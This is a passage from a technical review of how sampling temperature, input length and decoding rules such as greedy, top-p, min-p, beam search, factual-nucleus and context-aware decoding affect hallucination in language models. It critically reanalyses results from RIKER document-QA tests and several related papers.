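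The other three models had instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, whereas Arumugam and colleagues list Falcon separately as a baseline. This may explain the result, because training after the first stage tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the score gap between the two most likely first tokens of an answer in successive versions of Mistral-7B. The average gap was 1.59 in the base model, which had only the first stage of training, and 3.85 after tuning on human preferences. At T = 1, a gap of 1.59 makes the top token about 5 times as likely as the next, and a gap of 3.85 makes it 47 times as likely. The tuned model would need a temperature of about 2.4 to return to 5 to 1, so ordinary temperature settings affect it much less.

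### Errors that survive resampling

When a model's probabilities are more sharply peaked, sampling is less likely to replace its top answer with another, whether that top answer is right or wrong. Huang and colleagues ran base and tuned versions of five models on 22,267 factual questions with greedy decoding and counted confident errors, which they defined as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 of these errors each, and the tuned versions between 560 and 2,061.

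They then took 1,000 confident errors from the tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled ten new answers to each question at several temperatures. Persistence is the rate at which the same wrong answer recurred.

| Temperature | Persistence, Mistral | Persistence, Qwen | Right answer, Mistral | Right answer, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
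| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

At T = 0.7, a common default, about 70% of the errors recurred and the right answer rarely appeared. At T = 1, fewer than half recurred, but other wrong answers made up most of the difference. If all the figures are shares of samples, about 44% of Mistral's samples at T = 1 contained neither the original error nor the right answer.

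That reading is uncertain, because the paper describes persistence both as a share of errors and as a share of generated answers. The figures also look too low for such confident answers. Sampling at T = 1 should return a four-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 about 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Either many of the answers were much longer, or persistence counts only errors that most of the ten samples reproduced. In the second case, the share of samples that repeat the error would be higher than the table suggests.

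Sampling seldom produces the correct answer partly because the model ranks it too low. Huang and colleagues measured the rank of the true answer's first token when the model made a confident error. For general trivia questions, the median rank was 6 in Mistral and 5 in Qwen. For questions about obscure people and works, it was 42 in Mistral and 16 in Qwen. In Mistral, the true token scored 9.79 below the top token on average. With that gap, the wrong token is about 18,000 times as likely as the right one at T = 1 and still 134 times as likely at T = 2, when thousands of irrelevant tokens have also gained probability.

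Selecting confident errors picks out those least likely to change with temperature, and they made up only 11% of Mistral's errors and 13% of Qwen's. Temperature should affect the other errors more. Accuracy on the selected questions could only rise, since every greedy answer was wrong. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness (2025)* instead used questions that each model had already answered correctly and asked each one ten times at higher temperatures. Accuracy fell for every model on every dataset. Small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-14B lost less.

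Neither experiment measures how temperature affects a whole benchmark, but they match the two columns of the 700-question example. Mistral made 1,366 confident errors on the full set, so a 12.4% recovery rate at T = 1 would add about 169 right answers, or 0.8% of all questions. It also gave 4,133 confident right answers, and losing 4% of those to unlucky draws would cancel the gain.

### Mitigation at different temperatures

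Some mitigation methods, such as voting, depend on temperature by design. In voting, the model answers the same question several times and either gives the most common answer or abstains if the answers disagree. At T = 0 the samples are all the same, so voting has no effect. At a higher temperature it can remove errors caused by an unlucky sample, but a confident error tends to win the vote. When Huang and colleagues tried voting at T = 0.7 on the tuned Llama-3-8B, it removed 6.8% of the confident errors and kept 97.4% of the confident right answers.

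Raising the temperature further does little to improve methods that use disagreement as a warning sign. These methods are usually scored by the probability that a random wrong answer looks more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among Mistral's confident answers, the score rose only from 0.50 at T = 0 to 0.55 at T = 1. *From Tokens to Semantics* also found no consistent improvement across temperatures. It suggests that although higher temperatures produced answers with more varied meanings, some of that variety was unrelated to hallucination, and the best setting differed between datasets.

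In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) measured suppression directly by having GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model, rewrite 25 synthetic CVs to suit job advertisements. They tested it at four temperatures, with and without a defence against hallucination. Without the defence, the model added skills that the candidates had never claimed. The defence combined prompt rules against changing facts, a list of technology release dates, a filter for the names of cloud services, a count of bullet points, and a second model that reviewed the result.

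| Temperature | Errors per CV, defence off | Errors per CV, defence on | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 0.12 | 2.36 | 95.2% |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.16 | 1.96 | 92.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 1.56 | 90.7% |
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.24 | 1.56 | 86.7% |

The evidence that the defence works less well at T = 1 than at T = 0 is weak, although its measured effect was smaller on both scales. With the defence off, the number of errors varied so much between CVs that the standard deviation was larger than the mean at every temperature. At T = 0, the standard deviation was 3.84 and the mean was 2.48. The 95% confidence interval around that mean runs from 0.98 to 3.98 and includes the means at the other three temperatures, so the apparent fall in the error rate without the defence may be due to chance. With the defence on, the rates at the four temperatures are based on only 3,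 4, 4 and 6 errors.

The way the researchers counted errors is a bigger problem. Without the defence, most errors were names of cloud services from a provider that the candidate had not used in that job, such as Microsoft tools in a job that involved only Amazon's. These made up 55 of the 62 errors at T = 0 and 36 of the 45 at T = 1. The defence uses code to find such names and restores the original text. The evaluation then looks for them with the same code, so the count with the defence on is zero by construction, as Indukuri and Agrawal acknowledge. Excluding these errors, the defence reduced the total from 7 to 3 at T = 0 (57%) and from 9 to 6 at T = 1 (33%). Two of the three remaining errors at T = 0 were reworded job titles, which the researchers consider likely false alarms.

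The cleanest evidence comes from anachronisms, which the evaluation detects independently of the defence. In one, the model added "vector databases for semantic search" to a bank job from 2017 to 2019. With the defence on, anachronisms rose from 1 at T = 0 to 4 at T = 1, while without it they barely changed, from 7 to 8. Indukuri and Agrawal suggest that the model follows prompt rules less reliably when sampling is more random. That is plausible, but the rise could also be due to chance, since five errors assigned at random to two equal groups would split at least as unevenly as 1 to 4 three times in eight.

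At T = 0, the researchers also ran the prompt rules alone, without the filter, and detected no errors of any type. In that run, the count of cloud services was a real measurement. They did not repeat the run at higher temperatures, which would have been a better test because it could have shown whether the rules become less effective.

### What a low temperature can repair

A low temperature can prevent errors that come from sampling an unlikely token. This matters most for models with less sharply peaked probabilities, such as Falcon-7B, and probably matters more in long answers than in short ones. A low temperature cannot correct a wrong answer that the model ranks first. For much the same reason, *Toward Epistemic Stability (2026)*, a paper on industrial uses of language models, does not treat temperature as a way to reduce hallucinations. A low temperature also makes answers more repeatable,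 and at zero the model will usually repeat a wrong answer word for word. This can mislead a user who asks a question twice to check the answer.

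## A study that varied length and temperature together

Most experiments on input length or temperature vary only one of the two. In March 2026, JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI, which makes AI software for businesses, varied both in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*. Roig tested 35 models in more than 4,000 runs totaling about 172 billion tokens. The study offers evidence on whether length and temperature change the fabrication rate, and whether the effect of one depends on the other. It cannot measure a suppression effect because it did not compare runs with and without a mitigation method.

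### How the test works

Roig (2025) introduced the test, called RIKER, in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* as a way to know every right answer without asking people or another language model to grade. Most tests of this kind extract the answers from existing documents, whereas RIKER creates the documents from known facts. A program fills a database with invented facts, such as who leases which property to whom and at what rent, then inserts the facts into templates to produce leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. No language model writes any of the text, and the program can produce new documents at any time, so models cannot have seen them in training.

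The documents are also consistent with one another. The sales report on a lease names the agent who closed it, and that agent may also have a staff evaluation. This allows questions that span many documents.

RIKER has three groups of questions. Grounding questions ask for a fact in a single document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. Aggregation questions, such as how many leases a landlord has, require several documents. Probe questions have no supported answer. Some ask about people or companies that appear in no document, with names drawn from the same list as the names in the documents so that they look just as plausible. Others ask for a detail that a particular lease lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct reply to a probe is "Unknown" or "N/A", and the fabrication rate is the error rate on these questions.

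If a model gives the rent for a lease between two companies that don't exist, it must have made up the connection. A wrong pet deposit is more ambiguous because the model may have copied it from another lease. The 2025 paper used 10 leases at the shortest length and 60 at the longest, so longer inputs also contained more figures to copy.

In the 2026 study, Roig tested 35 open-weight models with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. The inputs were about 32K, 128K and 200K tokens long, and the temperatures were 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs of each combination. All 35 models took the test at 32K, but only 26 could accept 128K and only 11 took the test at 200K.

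### Fabrication at three lengths

The lowest fabrication rate of any model was 1.19% at 32K, 3.19% at 128K and 10.25% at 200K. These are best cases, since Roig picked each model's most favourable temperature and hardware after seeing the results. The median model at 32K fabricated on about a quarter of the probes.

The three minimums rise nearly ninefold, partly because they come from different sets of models. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at the two shorter lengths but does not accept 200K tokens. Among the 11 models tested at every length, the lowest rates were 7.04%, 7.99% and 10.25%, a rise of less than 50%. The averages in the last row cover only those 11 models.

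| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | – |
| Average of 11 models | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |

Most of the increase in the average comes after 128K, and two models account for much of it. GLM 4.6 was among the best models at 32K, but at 200K it fabricated on about 70% of the probes. GLM 4.7 also got much worse. Without these two, the average rises more evenly, from 26.3% to 29.8% and then 34.8%.

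Between 32K and 128K, the fabrication rate fell in 7 of the 26 models that took both tests. Roig points out that the three with the largest falls (Llama 3.2 1B, Granite 4.0 H Small and Llama 3.1 8B) performed poorly overall. Llama 3.1 8B's total accuracy dropped from 54% to 44% while its fabrication rate improved. A model that can no longer find answers in the documents may answer "Unknown" to more questions, including some it could have answered at 32K. That explanation fits GLM 4.7 less well, because its accuracy fell only from 86% to 83% while its fabrication rate dropped by about six points. GLM 4.7's improvement did not last at 200K.

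Some newer models fabricate on fewer than 10% of probes at 200K, which no model in Roig's study did. Lewis (2026), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*, tested 54 models and model variants at that length, and 18 stayed below 10%. Qwen3.5-397B, run in a mode that reasons in writing before answering, had fabrication rates of 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.3% at the three lengths. GPT-5.4 had rates of 1.6%, 0.4% and 0.7%. GLM 4.6 was again near 70% at the longest length.

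Lewis also found that accuracy fell less with length on the probes than on the other questions. At 128K, the average decline was 2.79% for probes and 16.5% for aggregation. The report is not independent of Roig's work. Signal65, the analysis firm that published it, provided the computers for Roig's experiments and describes the report as commissioned research from a collaboration with Kamiwaza.

### Different questions at different lengths

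RIKER uses a separate set of documents and questions for each length, whereas an ideal experiment on length would keep the questions and facts the same and change only the amount of surrounding text. The 2025 paper lists 110 questions at 32K, 301 at 128K and 525 at 200K. The numbers of probes in the 2026 study can be inferred from its fabrication rates, which fit 126, 180 and 233 probes, each asked eight times. With those counts, 1.19% would be 12 of 1,008 answers, 3.19% would be 46 of 1,440 and 10.25% would be 191 of 1,864.

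The eight runs repeat the same questions, so one question can produce up to eight fabrications. GLM 4.5's 12 fabrications at 32K could come from as few as two questions, and its 46 at 128K from as few as six. The near-tripling of the lowest rate may therefore depend on a few questions that happened to be in one set and not the other.

In the 2025 paper, Roig measured how much the choice of questions affects fabrication rates by having ten models answer four sets of 150 questions about the same documents. Qwen3 Next's rate varied from 18.0% to 21.7% between sets, a range of 3.7 points. In the 2026 study, its rate rose by 3.2 points between 32K and 200K, so different questions could account for the whole rise. Qwen3 235B varied even more between sets, from 11.2% to 18.5%. Averaging over models does not remove this effect, because all the models answer the same questions at a given length, and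 a harder set would raise most of their rates together.

GLM 4.6's rise of 62 points is far too large for this explanation, and both papers found a large rise in this model using different documents. In the 2025 paper, it fabricated on 10.2% of the probes at 32K, 22.9% at 128K and 78.6% at 200K. These results are good evidence that GLM 4.6 fails on very long inputs, whatever the cause, but a rise of two or three points in another model is weak evidence of an effect of length.

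Other results differ widely between the papers. At 32K, Qwen3 Next had a fabrication rate of 40.9% in the 2025 paper and 7.04% in the 2026 study. The 2025 paper also shows its rate falling to 9.6% at 128K, which would suggest that longer inputs reduce fabrication. Roig attributes the high figure to the small number of questions, and the arithmetic partly supports this explanation. The 40.9% is consistent with 36 fabrications in 88 answers, or 11 questions asked eight times each. If a model fabricates on a fifth of all such questions, it has about a one in six chance of fabricating on at least four of 11.

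The four larger sets allow a check. They contain 600 probes in total, and Qwen3 Next fabricated on 19.9% of them. The 2025 paper is inconsistent about their length, with 32K in a table and 128K in the text, but the token counts work out at about 27,500 per question, which fits 32K. These are the results at that length for eight of the models:

| Model | 2025 paper, 11 probes | 2025 paper, 600 probes | 2026 study, 126 probes |
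|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.19% |
| GLM 4.6 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 7.04% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 6.35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 34.1% | 15.5% | 19.84% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 12.20% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 40.9% | 19.9% | 7.04% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8% | 38.8% | 49.50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.4% | 45.0% | 41.67% |

The small test set can explain the drop from 40.9% to 19.9%, but not the further drop to 7.04%. The 2025 paper used only a temperature of 0.4, while the 2026 figures are for each model's best temperature. This difference probably accounts for a few points at most. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 235B did worse on the 2026 questions, so those questions were not simply easier. The two papers may have used different mixes of missing companies and missing details, which would affect some models more than others.

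Software may also have contributed. In the 2026 study, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 6.35% of the probes at 32K tokens on Nvidia hardware and 14.38% on AMD hardware. Roig suspects that the AMD machines ran an older version of the model-serving software. Hardware made little difference for most other models.

Both papers rank GLM 4.5 near the top and the two Llama models near the bottom, so RIKER separates good models from bad ones. Overall accuracy was also steadier than the fabrication rate. When Roig generated four sets of documents at 128K, the accuracy of GLM 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 varied by 1.5 points. But a model's fabrication rate can differ by ten points or more between versions of the test, which is more than most models' rates changed with length.

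### Finding facts and refusing to invent them

Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.18% of the grounding questions correctly at 32K, and GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.47%. But Llama fabricated answers to 49.50% of the probes, compared with 3.37% for GLM. The two models would have scored about the same on a test with only answerable questions.

GLM 4.5 Air must be better than Llama at detecting whether the documents contain an answer. If it had achieved its low rate just by abstaining more, it would have answered fewer grounding questions correctly. Roig suggests that developers trained some models specifically to resist fabrication. That is plausible, but the study did not compare training methods.

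Model size did not reliably predict fabrication. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the fabrication rate at 32K was 39.98% with 8 billion parameters, 49.50% with 70 billion and 26.51% with 405 billion. Roig argues that a model's family is a better predictor, but family was not reliable either, since GLM 4.7's rate was nearly 14 times that of GLM 4.5.

Across the 35 models at 32K, the correlation between the grounding score and the fabrication rate is about −0.7, calculated from the study's main results table. Models that find facts well usually fabricate less, so Roig's conclusion that grounding and fabrication resistance are "weakly correlated" understates the relationship. Important exceptions include Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, which found 96.73% of the facts but still fabricated on 28% of the probes.

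The two abilities can also decline at different rates. At 200K tokens, GLM 4.6 still answered 58% of the grounding questions correctly but fabricated answers to about 70% of the probes.

### Accuracy at different temperatures

Temperature affected accuracy much less than the choice of model did. At 32K, the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points, while the typical gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points. Some models had larger gaps, such as Llama 3.2 3B with 8.77 points and Llama 3.1 405B with 7.89.

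At 200K, most of the gaps were below 2 points. Roig suggests that the difficulty of long inputs overwhelms the effect of temperature, which would be an interaction between the two factors. But neither of those two Llama models was tested at 200K, so the gaps would have looked smaller even if no individual model's gap had changed. The larger number of questions at 200K also reduces random differences between temperatures. GLM 4.6 was an exception, with a gap of 7.54 points at 200K.

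Aggregation scores were more sensitive to temperature. GLM 4.6's varied by 11.87 points between temperatures at 128K, and Qwen 2.5 32B's by 10.61 points at 32K. Aggregation questions require a model to find and combine many facts, so one badly sampled token can make the answer wrong.

### Does a higher temperature reduce fabrication?

Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, and that setting the temperature to zero can therefore increase hallucination. The evidence comes from 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. Temperature zero had the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of them, and one of the three higher temperatures had the lowest in the other 48.

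This count compares temperature zero with the three higher temperatures combined. If temperature had no effect and all four settings were equally noisy, each would be best in a quarter of the combinations, or 22 to 23 of them. Temperature zero was best in 42, and the three higher temperatures were best in an average of 16 each.

| Assumption | Expected wins for T = 0, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Temperature has no effect, and all four settings are equally noisy | 22.5 |
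| Fabrication rises steadily with temperature in half the combinations and falls steadily in the other half | 45 |
| Fabrication falls steadily with temperature in every combination | 0 |
| Roig's result | 42 |

The result is close to what we would expect if higher temperatures raised the fabrication rate about as often as they lowered it. If the rate only rises or only falls as temperature increases, temperature zero is best where it rises, 1.0 is best where it falls, and no setting in between is ever best. On that assumption, the rate rose in 42 combinations and fell in 48. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time.

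The count also does not show that temperature zero is the safest choice. At T = 0, the eight runs mostly repeat the same answers, so averaging them removes little of the chance variation in a single run. At higher temperatures the runs differ more, and their average is steadier. A setting with a less stable average will come out best more often than the others, and also worst more often. Even if temperature had no real effect, this could raise the number of wins for T = 0 above an equal share of 22.5 and towards 45. The combinations are also not independent, because there are only 72 pairs of model and length, and 18 of the 90 combinations repeat a pair on other machines.

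The differences in fabrication were also small. Roig gives each model's fabrication rate at the setting with the best overall accuracy and at the setting with the least fabrication. These two rates differed by at most 3.54 points, for Llama 3.1 70B at 32K. For comparison, Qwen3 235B's fabrication rate at temperature zero was 24.01% on one Nvidia server and 21.63% on another of the same type. DeepSeek V3.1's rate at 128K rose from 7.71% at T = 0 to 9.79% at T = 1.

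A fairer count would compare only T = 0 with T = 1, so that each would do better half the time if temperature had no effect. It would also treat each length separately. Roig's count combines all three lengths, so it cannot show whether temperature affects fabrication differently in long inputs.

### Loops at low temperature

The study has much clearer evidence on coherence loss, in which a model repeats itself or writes on until the program cuts it off. Roig measured this as the share of replies that reached the maximum length. At 32K it was rare at any temperature in most models. At 128K and 200K it became more common, and it was usually most frequent at temperature zero:

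| Model and length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200K | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200K | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200K | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

Roig lists ten cases with notable coherence loss. In eight of them, including these five, the rate fell each time the temperature rose. In the other two, it was lower at T = 1 than at T = 0, with small deviations in between.

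Greedy decoding can make a loop permanent. It always picks the most probable next token, so once that token continues the repetition, the model keeps repeating, and each repetition can make the next one more likely. Sampling gives the model a chance to leave the loop. If each token of a loop has a probability of 0.999 at T = 1, the chance of staying in the loop for 5,000 tokens is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

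Here length and temperature do interact. At 32K, Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.7 had no coherence loss for a higher temperature to reduce. At 200K, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the loss by about 3.0 points for Qwen3 Next and 2.5 points for GLM 4.7. Someone who tested these models only at 32K would conclude that temperature has no effect on loops.

In the 2025 paper, Roig found that loops occurred mostly in replies to aggregation questions. In most models, fewer than 0.5% of replies to grounding questions and probes ended in a loop, so fewer loops do not mean fewer fabrications.

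Stopping the loops does not guarantee better answers either. In the 2025 paper, Roig raised GLM 4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1 at 200K, and the number of looping replies fell from 184 to 4 out of about 4,200. But overall accuracy also fell from 37% to 27%, and the net loss of roughly 420 correct answers was more than twice the number of loops prevented.

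## Decoding strategies, from greedy search to contrastive decoding

Temperature changes the probabilities of tokens, but a program still needs a rule for choosing one. General-purpose rules such as greedy decoding and top-p sampling work with the model's probabilities. Other methods are designed specifically to reduce hallucination. Factual-nucleus sampling becomes less random as a sentence proceeds, context-aware decoding strengthens the influence of a source document, and DoLa favours tokens that become more probable in the model's later layers.

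### Choosing from one distribution

Suppose a model has written "The Declaration of Independence was signed on" and gives the next token the probabilities in the second column, which are invented for this example. Most delegates signed on 2 August 1776, but 4 July is the famous date.

| Token | Model's probability | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.8 | Min-p, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
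| August | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| the | 0.15 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| parchment | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Thursday | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| paper | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding takes "July". Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and draws one of them at random. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, here three tokens (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.85). Min-p sampling keeps every token that is at least a given fraction as probable as the top one. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.04, so only "paper" drops out. In all three sampling methods, the program divides the surviving probabilities by their sum before it draws.

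If "July" had a probability of 0.95, top-p and min-p would keep nothing else, while top-k would still keep a second token, however poor.

Beam search extends several partial texts at once. With two beams, it first keeps "July" (0.40) and "August" (0.30). Suppose that "4" follows "July" with probability 0.6 and "2" follows "August" with probability 0.9. Suppose also that "2" follows "July" with probability 0.3, since Congress voted for independence on 2 July. Then "July 4" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24 and "August 2" has a probability of 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27, so beam search returns "August 2". Greedy decoding can't return "August 2" because it keeps only "July" after the first step.

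Temperature affects these rules differently. Suppose the vocabulary also contains 50,000 irrelevant tokens, each with a probability of one in ten million, or 0.5% in total. At T = 1, top-p still keeps three tokens. At T = 2, the irrelevant tokens hold 88% of the probability, so top-p keeps about 38,600 of them and picks one about 85% of the time. Min-p keeps none of them, because each is still 2,000 times less probable than "July". *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) describes min-p as stable at high temperatures, though researchers dispute whether it has any advantage over equally carefully tuned rivals.

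### Why the most probable text need not be true

Beam search found the right date only because of the numbers in the example. If "4" followed "July" with probability 0.8, "July 4" would have a probability of 0.32 and beam search would also return the wrong date. A better search for probable text removes errors only where the model gives the true text a higher probability than the false one.

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, found such errors in greedy output from a model with 530 billion parameters. The model named Gayle Forman, instead of Nicholas Sparks, as the author of the novel behind the film *The Best of Me*. Forman is also a novelist, though she writes for young readers, and the two names probably appear in similar sentences.

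An answer's probability can also be split between wordings. "August 2", "2 August" and "the second of August" are the same answer but different sequences of tokens. If each had a probability of 0.15 and "July 4" had 0.25, the correct date, August 2, would be more probable overall (0.45), but the most probable single sequence would be "July 4".

Voting over several samples avoids this problem, because it counts answers rather than wordings. In Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, the best deterministic method solved 28.8% of a set of school mathematics problems with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A vote over 20 samples solved 34.0% at a temperature of 0.5 and 36.9% at 0.9. A single sample did best at a lower temperature, so the best temperature depends on whether voting is used.

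### Repetition and hallucination

The most probable continuation of a text often repeats something already in it. Lee and colleagues had models of several sizes continue short factual statements, then measured the share of names and similar items in each continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. They also measured how often the continuations ended in repetition.

| Model size (parameters) | Errors, greedy | Errors, top-p 0.9 | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, top-p 0.9 |
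|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% | 33.1% | 0.2% |
| 8.3 billion | 28.1% | 40.6% | 19.4% | 0.1% |
| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 0.1% |

Greedy decoding made fewer errors at every model size. From 1.3 billion parameters upwards, its advantage stayed at 12.5 points, a relative reduction in errors of 24% for the smallest of those three models and 37% for the largest. Part of this advantage may come from repetition, since repeated text adds no new names that could be wrong. When asked to continue a sentence about lung cancer, the largest model kept repeating the same American Cancer Society statistic.

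Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, examined this trade-off directly. They asked models to list 25 items for each of 95 subjects, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. No subject had more than 15 correct answers. They marked each item as correct, repeated or hallucinated. With greedy decoding, Pythia-12B, an open model without instruction tuning, nearly always produced correct items first, then hallucinated ones, then repeats.

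As the researchers raised the temperature, the model repeated fewer items and invented more. It also gave fewer correct items, possibly because sampling sometimes skips a correct item that the model considers unlikely. Asking for 25 items pushes a model to either repeat items or invent them, but models still invented items when the researchers removed the number from the prompt. The experiment tested only temperature, not top-p or top-k.

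Larger Pythia models also repeated less and invented more. On lists about people who do not exist, the share of invented items rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Readers notice a loop at once but may never notice a plausible false item, so a team that tunes decoding until the output looks clean can end up with more hallucinations. Higher temperatures also reduced loops in Roig's long-document tests, but those tests did not show an increase in hallucinations on the probe questions, perhaps because the answers are short.

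### Comparisons across models and tasks

Shi, Yang and colleagues compared 14 decoding methods. They measured factuality with FActScore, which splits generated text into single facts and reports the share that are correct. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, beam search scored 47.8%, temperature sampling 45.1%, top-p 44.8%, greedy decoding 44.7% and top-k 44.1%. They conclude that deterministic methods tend to hallucinate less, since the three best were all deterministic. But greedy decoding, which is also deterministic, scored below four of the six sampling methods. The comparison also favours methods with adjustable settings, because they report each method at its best setting for each dataset and greedy decoding has none to adjust.

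In practice, people use one setting for many tasks. When the researchers fixed the settings, the average performance of temperature sampling fell by 11.6% on the base model and 3.9% on the chat model.

The model matters more than the decoding rule. On the mathematics problems, the standard deviation between methods was 23% of the average score for the base Llama-2-7B and 6% for its chat version. For the 70-billion-parameter models, it was 12% for the base version and 2% for the chat version. The decoding rule seems to matter less in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones, which fits the sharply peaked probabilities that Huang and colleagues measured in tuned models. For today's much larger and more heavily tuned models, the choice between greedy decoding and moderate sampling probably has little effect on average accuracy.

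Presacan and colleagues tested 11 methods on five medical tasks with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Beam search had the best average rank, and top-p, top-k and a related sampling method had the worst ranks. In question answering with MedAlpaca-7B, a medical model, beam search scored 0.42, greedy decoding 0.38 and top-k 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. But across all tasks, deterministic methods had a median advantage of only 0.003. The medical models were more sensitive to the decoding method than the general-purpose ones.

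Those scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so a single wrong dose in an otherwise matching sentence would hardly lower them. Presacan and colleagues also used only 100 examples per task. Their results give a reason to test beam search in medical systems, but do not show that it hallucinates less.

### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues designed factual-nucleus sampling to get some of greedy decoding's accuracy without its loops. They reasoned that randomness does less harm at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are acceptable, than near the end, where a name or date has to fit what came before. The method is top-p sampling with a p that shrinks. For the t-th token of a sentence,

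pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹),

where λ sets how fast p decays and ω is a floor. At each new sentence p returns to its starting value.

With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the first token has a p of 0.9, the second 0.81 and the fifth 0.59, and p stays at 0.3 from the twelfth token on. In the sentence about the Declaration, the date begins at the eighth word. If each word is one token, p has fallen to 0.43 by then, so the program keeps "July" and "August". Ordinary top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would also have kept "the" and "parchment". If p were near its floor of 0.3, the method would keep only "July" and make the same mistake as greedy decoding.

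The settings move the output along the trade between errors and repetition. These are results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model:

| Decoding | Errors | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 7.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.5, ω = 0.2 | 39.3% | 16.1% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% |

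Lowering p in ordinary top-p sampling also reduces errors, so a comparison with p = 0.9 alone would overstate the benefit of factual-nucleus sampling. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested top-p with values down to 0.3, and found that factual-nucleus sampling made fewer errors at the same level of repetition.

They also applied the method to models they had trained further on Wikipedia text to improve factuality. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it cut the error rate relative to top-p by 10.3 points before this training and 8.0 points after it. In the trained 530-billion-parameter model, it cut the rate by 3.8 points, from 18.3% to 14.5%. The method removed a roughly constant share of top-p's errors (20%, 25% and 21%), so its absolute benefit shrank as the models improved.

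These results are for models from 2022 freely continuing a prompt. Lee and colleagues did not vary the temperature. A higher temperature would undo some of the restriction, because it would take more tokens to reach the same p. At T = 2, for example, "July" has a probability of about 0.28, so even with p at its floor of 0.3, the program would keep "August" as well.

### Context-aware decoding

Grounding fails when a model has the right document and still answers from memory. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi and colleagues illustrate this with LLaMA, an early open model, which read that Argentina had won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and still answered that it had won twice. Context-aware decoding runs the model two times for each token, with the document and without it, and combines the scores:

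new score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document.

In terms of probabilities, the new probability of a token is proportional to

p(with) × (p(with) / p(without))^α.

The method favors tokens that the document made more probable. At α = 0 it is the same as ordinary decoding. The table applies it to the World Cup question, using invented probabilities for two cases. In the first, the document is correct and the model's knowledge is outdated. In the second, the model's knowledge is correct, but the document wrongly adds a fourth title in 1990.

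| Document | Answer | Without document | With document | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Two | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Correct | Three | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
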